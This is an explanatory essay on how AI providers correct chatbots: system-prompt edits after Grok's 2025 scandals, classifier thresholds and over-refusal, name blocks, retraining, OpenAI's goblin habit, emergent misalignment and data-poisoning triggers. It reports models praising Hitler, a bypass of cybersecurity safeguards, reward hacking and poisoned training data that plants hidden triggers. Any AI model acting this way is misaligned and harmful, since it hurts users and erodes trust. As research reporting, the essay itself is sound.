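Models follow rules less reliably as conversations get longer. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 50-turn conversations with eleven models, ten of which anyone can download. Between the first turn and the last, compliance fell by an average of 26 percent with a single rule and 38 percent with three rules. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12 percent on a single rule. When the user replaced the old rule with a new one, compliance returned to its starting level, then fell again, often faster than before. It might therefore help for a provider to repeat an important line partway through a conversation, although the researchers did not test this.

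The user gave the rule in both studies, so they are only indirect evidence about system prompts. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions in as few as eight rounds of conversation. The suggested explanation is that the system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows and eventually outweighs it. If that is right, the line in the system prompt is weakest for someone like Ruth, who has spent evenings telling the chatbot why her doctor is wrong.

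### Grok in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok, a chatbot that answers posts on the social network X. In 2025, xAI blamed system instructions for two public scandals and edited Grok's prompt to deal with a third set of problems.

On May 14, Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts, including a video of a cat drinking water. This went on for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process early that morning and made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised stricter checks, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its system prompts.

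If this account is right, removing the instruction removed the cause. But xAI did not disclose who had changed the prompt or how. It had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that the company left unclear whether the May edit also explained why Grok had questioned the Holocaust death toll.

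The July episode was worse. On July 4 Musk announced that Grok had improved "significantly." Four days later it was praising Hitler, posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler." xAI suspended its replies that evening and apologized at the end of the week. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update to code upstream of the chatbot, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, had added old instructions the company no longer meant to use. They were active for 16 hours.

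To find the cause, xAI's staff removed parts of the instructions and watched whether the behavior changed, a method called ablation. They settled on three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." The others instructed it to understand a post's tone and reflect it in the reply, and to answer like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that together these lines made Grok echo the hatred already in a thread. The company deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

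There are two reasons to doubt that this is the whole story, and the first concerns the model. xAI's statement, as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), called the cause "independent of the underlying language model." But on July 12 Musk wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both "MechaHitler" and the opposite political extreme. After several hours of trying to fix this with the system prompt, he complained of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level," in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). The head of the company therefore thought that the model was part of the problem and that a prompt could not fix it.

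xAI's experiments could not settle this. Ablation can show that Grok would not have posted those replies without the three lines. To show that the model played no part, the company would have to give the same lines to a different model and get similar replies. An instruction to match the tone of a thread could make one model rude and another a Nazi, depending on what each had learned. The two statements are compatible if the old instructions brought out a tendency that was already in the model, in which case deleting them was partly a mitigation.

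The other reason to doubt xAI's explanation is that Willison could not find the line it blamed, about political correctness, in the company's published prompt history. xAI had been publishing its prompts since May, after an earlier prompt scandal. The explanation could still be true, since instructions added by a separate piece of code might never have been in the published files.

On July 15 xAI announced another edit, for its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its answer. When they asked what it thought about something, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) found the added sentences. One required that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok, Musk or xAI. Another instructed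 the model not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added "even when asked" to that instruction.

By xAI's account, nobody had told Grok 4 to consult Musk's opinions, so the new sentence suppressed a habit that the model would still have without it. The surname problem came from the web, where Grok's posts of July 8 had become a joke that the next model was reading about. Deleting the old instructions had stopped new posts like those but left copies online, which then caused this new failure.

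### What a published prompt lets outsiders check

xAI publishes its prompts on GitHub, a website where developers store code. GitHub records each saved change, called a commit, with its date and the lines that it added or removed. When the company announced the July 15 edit, anyone could compare the announcement with the actual words and see the later addition. People with direct access to the model can go further. They can run it with and without the new line and measure whether the line makes any difference.

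*xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a news report on the May release, names xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major AI companies that had made their system prompts public by then.

But outsiders cannot tell from GitHub whether the published file is the one the chatbot is using. Willison found xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested updating the repository automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt. That would still leave out some of what the model reads, such as the posts in a thread or text that other code inserts. It might also have missed the May edit, since an employee who can get around a review can probably bypass a publishing script too.

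Publishing the prompts also doesn't give people a right to challenge them. Beebom's *xAI Responds to Grok's "White Genocide" Posts, Blames Unauthorized Modification* quotes xAI's promise that the public could review its prompts and "give feedback on every prompt change." Someone who objects to a line can now quote it exactly and say when it appeared, which is much more than Ruth could do with her transcript. But xAI has not promised to respond or give its reasons.

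### Is "do not mention X" a correction or a concealment?

Companies sometimes respond to an unwanted remark by forbidding it. OpenAI, for example, told one of its models not to talk about goblins. Such an instruction may correct the behavior or only hide it, depending partly on what the complaint was about.

The case for calling a system prompt change a correction is that chatbots affect people through what they write. An official who keeps a private prejudice out of every decision gives applicants what they are owed. Someone who asked Grok about a cat video and got a lecture about South Africa wanted the lectures to stop, and a reliable ban on raising the subject unprompted would have done that without depriving anyone of an answer they wanted.

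Telling a model to avoid a concept may conceal the concept rather than remove it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told small models to avoid a concept and kept only the answers that obeyed. Simple detectors trained on the models' internal activity still found the concept there, much more strongly than when the prompt had not mentioned it. The concept also continued to influence the answers. In their illustration, a model describing a kitchen without using the word "knife" may still drift toward cutting boards and chopping.

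The internal traces alone are weak evidence of concealment, since a model presumably has to represent a word to avoid it. Their influence on the answers matters more. If a chatbot has learned to favor one political side, forbidding the phrase that revealed the slant leaves the slant in place and removes the sign that let users notice it.

A ban can also fail outright. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one-word answers while forbidding the obvious word, as in asking for the capital of France without "Paris." Across 40,000 answers, the chance of a violation roughly followed this curve:

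$$P(\text{violation}) = \sigma(-2.95 + 2.76\,P_0)$$

$P_0$ is the probability that the model would have given the word with no ban, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The curve runs from about 5 percent for words the model was unlikely to use anyway to about 45 percent for words it was almost certain to use. So the ban was least reliable for the words the model was most likely to use, which are the ones a company would most want to ban. In 27 percent of the cases where the model's most likely answer still broke the ban, naming the word in the ban had made it more probable. Larger models do better. In tests by McCauley and colleagues, GPT-5.4 followed rules on format and wording, including bans on words, 97.9 percent of the time.

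The concealment argument is right when the remark was a symptom of another problem, or when users need to hear about the forbidden topic. Both are true in Ruth's case. If the company forbade its chatbot to mention stopping epilepsy tablets, the chatbot could no longer warn the next user that stopping them suddenly can cause a seizure. It might still agree with Ruth that her doctor never listens and praise her for trusting her own body, and she could conclude from this that she should stop taking the tablets.

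## Changing classifiers, filters and access rules

The company could check each answer before Ruth reads it, instead of giving the model another instruction. A classifier, usually a smaller language model, can score the text and block any answer that scores above a threshold. The chatbot's model and system prompt stay the same.

### How a classifier decides what to block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built classifiers against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Staff first wrote a "constitution," a list of topics to block and topics to allow, which is separate from the document that shapes Claude's character. For example, it blocks advice on buying restricted chemicals but allows high-school chemistry. A language model then wrote sample questions and answers on these topics, and Anthropic trained the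 classifiers on them along with ordinary harmless messages. One classifier scores the user's message. Another scores the chatbot's answer and updates that score with each token, so the software can stop an answer partway through.

After a successful challenge, the company can change the classifier's threshold, its training examples, its list of topics, or what happens after it flags a question. Changing the threshold is quickest because it is a single number. Adding training examples or rewriting the list of topics requires retraining the classifier. The company can also set the software to respond to a flag by refusing, passing the question to a less capable model, or showing a fixed message.

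Ruth's complaint calls for a classifier that covers a new topic. Lowering the threshold on a classifier for overdoses and suicide would mostly flag more conversations about those subjects. The company would have to write a rule against encouraging people to stop taking prescribed medicines, while allowing questions about side effects and how doctors reduce a dose. The classifier would also have to read the answer together with the conversation, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do, because "trust your body" looks harmless without the context that it is about epilepsy tablets.

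### The trade-off in numbers

Ruth wants more blocking, but other people complain that a chatbot refuses reasonable questions. Moving the threshold of a given classifier helps one side and hurts the other.

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million messages, of which 1,000 truly break a rule. A classifier catches 95 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of everything else. It catches 950 violations and misses 50. But 0.5 percent of the other 9,999,000 messages is 49,995, so the classifier flags 50,945 messages in total, and 98 percent of them are innocent. In general:

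$$\text{innocent share of flags} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of messages that break the rule, $t$ is the share of violations the classifier catches, and $f$ is the share of innocent messages it wrongly flags. Nearly all flagged messages are innocent because $f$, at 0.5 percent, is 50 times as large as $\pi$, at 0.01 percent. *Censorship Resistance* (2014), a study of internet censorship, notes that when a government filter's rate of wrongful flags is similar to or higher than the share of traffic the censor is looking for, much of what the filter catches is innocent, and sometimes almost all of it.

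The table shows what could happen if the company moved the threshold. The second row is the example above, and the other rates are invented.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Innocent messages flagged | Innocent share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 990 | 10 | 199,980 | 99.5% |
| Low | 950 | 50 | 49,995 | 98% |
| High | 800 | 200 | 5,000 | 86% |
| Very high | 500 | 500 | 500 | 50% |

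Going from the second row to the first catches 40 more violations and flags about 150,000 more innocent messages, or 3,750 for each extra violation caught. That may be justified if the violation is help with a nerve agent but not if it is a rude joke. It also depends on what happens to flagged messages. If the software only sends them to a slower second check, most of the people who wrote the innocent ones will not notice.

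When a filter misses a violation, a victim like Ruth may have a transcript and a story that a newspaper can print. When it blocks a harmless question, the user usually loses a few minutes and may never find out why. A provider that reacts to one scandal at a time will therefore tend to lower its blocking thresholds, unless enough paying customers complain about refusals.

A better classifier can block dangerous material and also let more harmless requests through. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs made with AI, includes a test in which models assessed 844 biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 percent of the toxins and 7 percent of the harmless sequences. These refusals may have come from the models themselves and not from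 classifiers around them, but the comparison shows that two systems can block a similar share of dangerous material while refusing very different shares of harmless material.

### Anthropic's published refusal rates

The first version that Sharma and colleagues tested refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. They expanded the list of permitted topics, varied the training examples and reset the thresholds. With the same kind of rules, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. A version that covered only chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7 percent. It blocked more than 95 percent of automated attempts to extract dangerous information, compared with 14 percent for the model alone.

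The 0.38 figure represents about 19 additional refusals in 5,000 conversations, too few to estimate the rate precisely. It is also an average across all users. The classifiers wrongly flagged 26 percent of harmless chemistry questions from a very hard test, compared with 1.5 percent on an easier test. A working chemist might therefore see refusals daily, while someone who uses Claude to plan dinners would probably never see one.

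The researchers chose the thresholds by first limiting how much wrongful refusals could rise, for example by at most 0.5 percentage points in longer conversations from a public collection. They then picked the settings that caught the most violations within those limits. Someone who objects to over-blocking can therefore dispute how high Anthropic set the limits, though few users would know they exist.

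*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needed 3.5 percent as much computing as the previous generation. A very simple check monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second classifier that uses more computing. The system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. Anthropic ran it in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic during December 2025, and it flagged 0.05 percent of queries.

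Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of their 0.05 percent refusal rate with the earlier 0.38 percent exaggerates the gain. They also measured a previous-generation system, which refused 0.073 percent of production traffic. Compared with that system, refusals fell by about a third and computing use fell much more. Using less computing also matters to challengers, because a company can more easily agree to check every conversation for a new problem if the check takes almost no computing.

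Flagging even 0.05 percent of 10 million messages produces 5,000 flags. If only 1,000 of the 10 million messages broke a rule, at least four in five of those flags would be wrong.

### Fable 5, challenged from both sides

Within two months of releasing Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, Anthropic had changed the model's classifiers twice, once to block more and once to block less. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this a "safety margin." It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

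The first challenge was that the classifiers blocked too little. Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, trained a new classifier with the government's help, and brought Fable 5 back on July 1. The new classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

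This affected programmers, and Anthropic itself thought the gain in safety was small. It found in tests that weaker models, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack demonstration that had alarmed officials. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report. But if Anthropic was right, a successful challenge made the product worse for many people to fix a minor weakness.

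Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and the software sent them to a less capable model, Opus 5. Anthropic had expected this to frustrate people. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to spell out in detail which harmless uses are allowed, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, these changes cut biology-related rerouting by about 85 percent. People asking about lab results or symptoms benefited most, while professional biologists benefited little because Fable 5 still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

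A company can also reduce blocks by permitting more. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards in its coding tool intervened about 60 percent less often per session, partly because the company decided to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write attacks that use them. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down by about 60 percent and biology blocks by about 40 percent. Anthropic considers the safeguards as robust as before, but the number of blocks alone cannot confirm this, since a classifier that missed more violations would also block less.

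Rerouting a question is less restrictive than refusing it because the user still gets an answer, and Anthropic promised to notify Fable 5's users when a cybersecurity block reroutes their question. But the answer may be worse. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, an older model finished the task when Fable 5.1's safeguards intervened. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent with its full safeguards, while the same model with looser safeguards, called Mythos 5.1, scored 60.9 percent.

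### Blocks on people's names

A filter can be much cruder than a classifier. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely claimed that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Hood was the whistleblower who had exposed the wrongdoing, and he threatened to sue. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the dispute ended that April, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Within months, ChatGPT could not process Hood's name at all.

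By late 2024, users had found several other names with the same effect, including those of law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain and television anchor David Faber. 404 Media's *Not Just “David Mayer”* reports that typing a blocked name anywhere in a prompt, even mid-conversation, ended the answer with an error message. The software apparently matched the text of the name without judging what the answer said about the person.

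The filter stopped ChatGPT from falsely calling Hood a criminal, as he had asked, but it also stopped ChatGPT from accurately describing him as a whistleblower. Ars Technica found that the filter did not block the same names for developers who used OpenAI's models directly, so another company's chatbot built on those models could still have repeated the false claim.

ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment accusation against Turley and cited a newspaper article that never existed. He wrote about it in April 2023 but had not sued. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT* (2024), he recounts that for more than a year people who looked up his name got an error. He told The New York Times (*Why Wouldn’t ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor’s Name?*, 2024) that it was chilling for academics to be "effectively erased by the program after the error was raised." OpenAI never contacted him about it. Zittrain's name was also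 blocked, though he had not asked for this and didn't know the reason. Mark Walters had sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, but his name was not blocked.

Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* argues that OpenAI wrote the blocks into its software to avoid nuisance legal threats. That fits Hood's case, but it does not easily explain why Zittrain's name was blocked and Walters's was not. OpenAI would not comment on individual cases and said only that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy.

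People who shared a blocked name had the least say. The name "David Mayer" also stopped ChatGPT from responding until early December 2024, when OpenAI removed the block and explained that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Hundreds or thousands of people may have that name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who could not get help sorting a class list that included a David Mayer. One David Mayer, a theater professor in Manchester who died in 2023, had payments frozen and travel disrupted in his last years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. OpenAI would not say whether the two problems were connected.

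People who shared the blocked name got relief because the bug became a public joke. If the block had been deliberate, someone named David Mayer would have had to ask OpenAI to lift a protection it had given another person. A classifier that checked only for the false accusation would not have harmed the namesakes or Hood's reputation as a whistleblower, though it would sometimes have missed reworded versions of the accusation.

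### Sending one kind of question elsewhere

In July 2024, after President Joe Biden withdrew from the election, Grok falsely told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had already passed in nine states, implying that Kamala Harris could not replace him there. It repeated this answer for more than a week. On August 5, the secretaries of state of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington wrote to Musk, asking that Grok send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the secretaries' national association. Later that month, Grok began showing a notice above its election answers that directed users to Vote.gov, a federal website.

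A fixed message like this is easy to add and, unlike a corrected answer, sends people to a website that officials keep up to date. It helped voters who wanted to know how to register. However, Vote.gov is a guide to registering and voting, so it would not have answered the question Grok got wrong, which was whether a party could still replace its candidate. The notice also did not reach people who had read the false answer in July, and it did not limit the election images Grok could produce.

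A redirect suits Ruth's case fairly well. If a classifier detected that a user was about to stop an epilepsy drug, the software could show a short warning about seizures and a pharmacist helpline number. Users for whom the referral is useless would be worse off, such as someone who has already spoken to the pharmacist and wants help understanding the advice. Their number depends on how broadly the company defines the topic.

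### Exemptions for approved users

When a classifier blocks too much, the company can keep the threshold and exempt people who prove they have a good reason to ask. Anthropic was already doing this for a few users in 2025, after checking whether their organizations were legitimate, followed its policies and protected information well. It has since expanded the practice. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biomedical research, and organizations in those fields can apply to use it.

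Exempting verified users from a filter can prevent many false flags. Suppose a fifth of the 49,995 wrongly flagged messages in the earlier example came from security researchers, chemists and others who could prove what they do. Exempting them would spare about 10,000 messages without changing the filter for anyone else. Violations are presumably also rarer among people whose identity the company has checked, so the exemption would let few violations through.

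Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions for three tiers of security work. Defense Access covers tasks such as analyzing malicious software, and individuals can apply for it with a government ID and possibly a live selfie. Red Team Access covers authorized attacks on an organization's own systems and is open only to organizations, with up to 75 approved users. Specialized Access covers tests on critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though Red Team Access reviews were taking longer in October 2026. It has no target response time for Specialized Access.

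With some exceptions for organizations, members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. Their approval doesn't cover work for clients, which needs a separate application. Approved users may still run into wrongful blocks. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

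Large firms with certificates and compliance staff therefore gain the most. A freelance tester who wants to do offensive work must qualify as an organization, and people on Claude's free plan can't apply. In the worked example, the other 40,000 wrongly flagged messages come from students, patients and curious people who have no professional credentials. Only a more accurate classifier or a higher threshold would help them.

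## Retraining, model editing and the next version

A classifier can stop a bad answer from reaching Ruth, but the model still produces it. To change the answer everywhere, the company has to change the model.

### How retraining works

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the answers the company wants. Staff, or another model, write conversations like Ruth's and end each with a good reply. The reply might take her tiredness seriously, warn that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, and suggest asking about a different dose. Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's weights and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that it answers the conversation $x$ with the reply $y$. One step of training on one example is then:

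$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient, $\nabla$, is the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the probability of the good reply. $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

The company can also change the reward signals used in reinforcement learning, which doesn't require anyone to write an ideal reply. If the total score is a weighted sum of several signals, the company could add one that lowers the score of replies encouraging users to stop taking a prescribed medicine, or reduce the weight of one that rewards agreeing with the user. Either change can upset the balance among the signals, as OpenAI's signal based on user ratings apparently did in April 2025.

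A third option is to filter out training examples that teach the behavior. This doesn't change a model that has already learned from them, so it only helps in later training.

### Why a correction spreads

Every answer comes from the same weights. When a training step makes the reply $y$ more likely in Ruth's conversation, it also changes the probability of some other reply $y'$ in some other conversation $x'$. For a small step, the change is approximately:

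$$\Delta \log p(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x)$$

The dot product measures how far the two replies depend on the same weights in the same direction, and it is zero only if they have no such overlap. In Tomas's benefits office the equivalent quantity is always zero. In a language model the product may be tiny for a question about car repair, but training takes many steps, and small effects can add up. The formula also covers only one pair of replies at a time, and nobody can compute it for everything users might ask.

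The company needs some of this spread because it cannot write an example for every medicine and every kind of user. It wants examples about epilepsy tablets to change the model's answers about blood-pressure tablets too. But it cannot choose where the spread stops. The same examples might make the model send people to a doctor when they ask about vitamins, and the company would have to test for that regression.

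### The goblins

OpenAI ran into this problem with a harmless habit. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the cause.

Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar in tone, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase didn't seem especially alarming at the time. But GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, mentioned creatures even more often, and a new analysis found the first clue to the cause.

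ChatGPT's users could choose a personality, including "Nerdy," whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin." On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI had meant to reward playfulness and didn't realize it was also rewarding mentions of these creatures.

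OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the mentions of goblins appeared in responses without it. The company found that, over the course of training, creature words became more common without the prompt by nearly the same proportion as with it. It attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made the words more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the examples made the model still more likely to use the words. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples that mentioned goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

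OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI's employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, so the company added an instruction to the Codex prompt.

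The instruction became public when OpenAI posted some of Codex's code on GitHub. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that it appeared twice in the prompt and told the model never to mention these creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. OpenAI then published a command that lets users run Codex without the instruction. When they do, the model mentions goblins again because the habit is still in its weights.

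### A fix can miss the next version

Companies start training one model while people are still complaining about another. A repaired reward or cleaned dataset affects only models that go through that stage of training afterward. Suppose Ruth complains in June, the company begins training its next model in July, and its engineers find the cause in September. The model Ruth used needs a patch, and so does the one released in October, because it was trained with the same faulty reward. The model after that is the first one trained with the repaired reward. Users who read in September that the company had found the problem may encounter it again in the October model.

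The company could restart the October model's training, but that might be very expensive and delay the rest of the release. OpenAI used a prompt instruction for GPT-5.5 in Codex, which was a reasonable response to the goblin problem. The case for delaying the release is much stronger when the model gives advice that can cause a seizure.

Removing the faulty reward also leaves behind the answers the model wrote while being trained with it. If the company reuses those answers as training examples, a new model can pick up the behavior without ever being trained with the reward. OpenAI could find contaminated examples by searching for "goblin," though it still had to check whether mentions of frogs were part of the same problem. Answers that encourage someone to distrust her doctor have no single word in common, so finding them would take a classifier, which would miss some and wrongly flag others.

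### Narrow training with broad effects

Narrow training can change how a model treats people as well as its style. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaws. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment.

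*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, found that training a model on bad advice can make it misaligned on unrelated questions. The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set, then asked 44 unrelated questions and used another model to judge whether the answers showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and the correct ones did not. Asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because reviewers are less likely to catch them.

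Reward signals can also cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, which reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that favored inaccurate replies in one field, and they saw this effect for many of the fields they tried. A grader gives only a score, with no example to imitate, so the researchers suspect the training strengthened something the model already contained.

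Researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning to find out why training it on bad answers in one field made it behave badly in others. One pattern, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, became more active in all the misaligned models. Adding that pattern to the original GPT-4o made it give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The researchers think the model learned to imitate many kinds of people from its original training text. On this account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens its imitation of the kind of person who would give them, and that kind of person behaves badly in other fields too.

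In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from a training collection for the source of such patterns and found that the patterns matched stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that the researchers generated from the same content did. A provider that is filtering data after a complaint may therefore gain more from checking its question-and-answer examples than from removing stories about villains.

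Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested whether a different learning schedule could teach a model a narrow task equally well with less damage to its other behavior, and found no strong example. However, the model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterward. If this carries over to ordinary corrections, a provider might be able to guess which subjects a fix will disturb and test those first.

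### Undoing it with 120 examples

The effects of good training examples can also spread beyond their subject. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, the share of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1 percent, a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on a similar number of correct health answers instead reduced the share to 0.5 percent, even though the misalignment came from training on code.

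Writing 120 examples takes days rather than months, which is encouraging for a company in a hurry. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers focus on checking the data they use near the end of training. A short round of corrective training at that stage could also repair a model whose training began too early to include a root-cause fix.

But those percentages overstate the repair. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors remained above their original levels. Retraining on health answers mostly stopped the misbehavior from spreading to other subjects, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code, the original fault, than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for other kinds of misalignment.

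Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a more serious gap. They also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The models passed the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the insecure code training, for example when it asked for the answer as a Python string (text written the way a program would use it).

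Mixing good and bad examples had the same effect. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80 percent of them ordinary and 20 percent fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip. When 20 percent of the training data was insecure code, 22.3 percent of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned if a system prompt asked for a coding format, compared with less than 0.4 percent without that prompt.

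These findings are consistent with the success with 120 examples, because Wang and colleagues tested with ordinary questions, while Dubiński and colleagues added reminders of the bad training. But they make that success less reassuring. A company that retrains its chatbot after Ruth's complaint and tests it on simple questions about medicines could get a perfect score. The behavior might still return in long evening conversations with someone who feels that her doctor never listens, because the model learned it in conversations like those.

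### When clean data makes bad data stronger

A company that can't find all its bad training examples might try to outnumber them with good ones. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that this can create the problem it is meant to solve.

In the main experiment, researchers told the small model Qwen3-8B always to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up another copy's habits from such unrelated data, but a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number lists, written for other users without the instruction about German. The model trained on the mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never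 when it didn't. Extra training on the original 5,000 lists did not have this effect, and training on twenty times as many lists of the same kind, without any ordinary ones, produced at most 4 percent German.

The effect also appeared when no behavior was transferred from one model to another. The table compares training on only the "poisoned" examples with training on a mix of poisoned and clean ones.

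| What the researchers measured | Poisoned only | Mixed with clean |
|---|---|---|
| German answers to prompts that mention Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers in a 19th-century manner, after training on obsolete bird names linked to Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers under a prompt that allowed cheating, after training on examples of cheating | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digits that an image classifier misread as 7 when they had a white patch | 9.8% | 60.5% |

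Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the strength of a habit in an answer is

$$h = a\,T + b\,M$$

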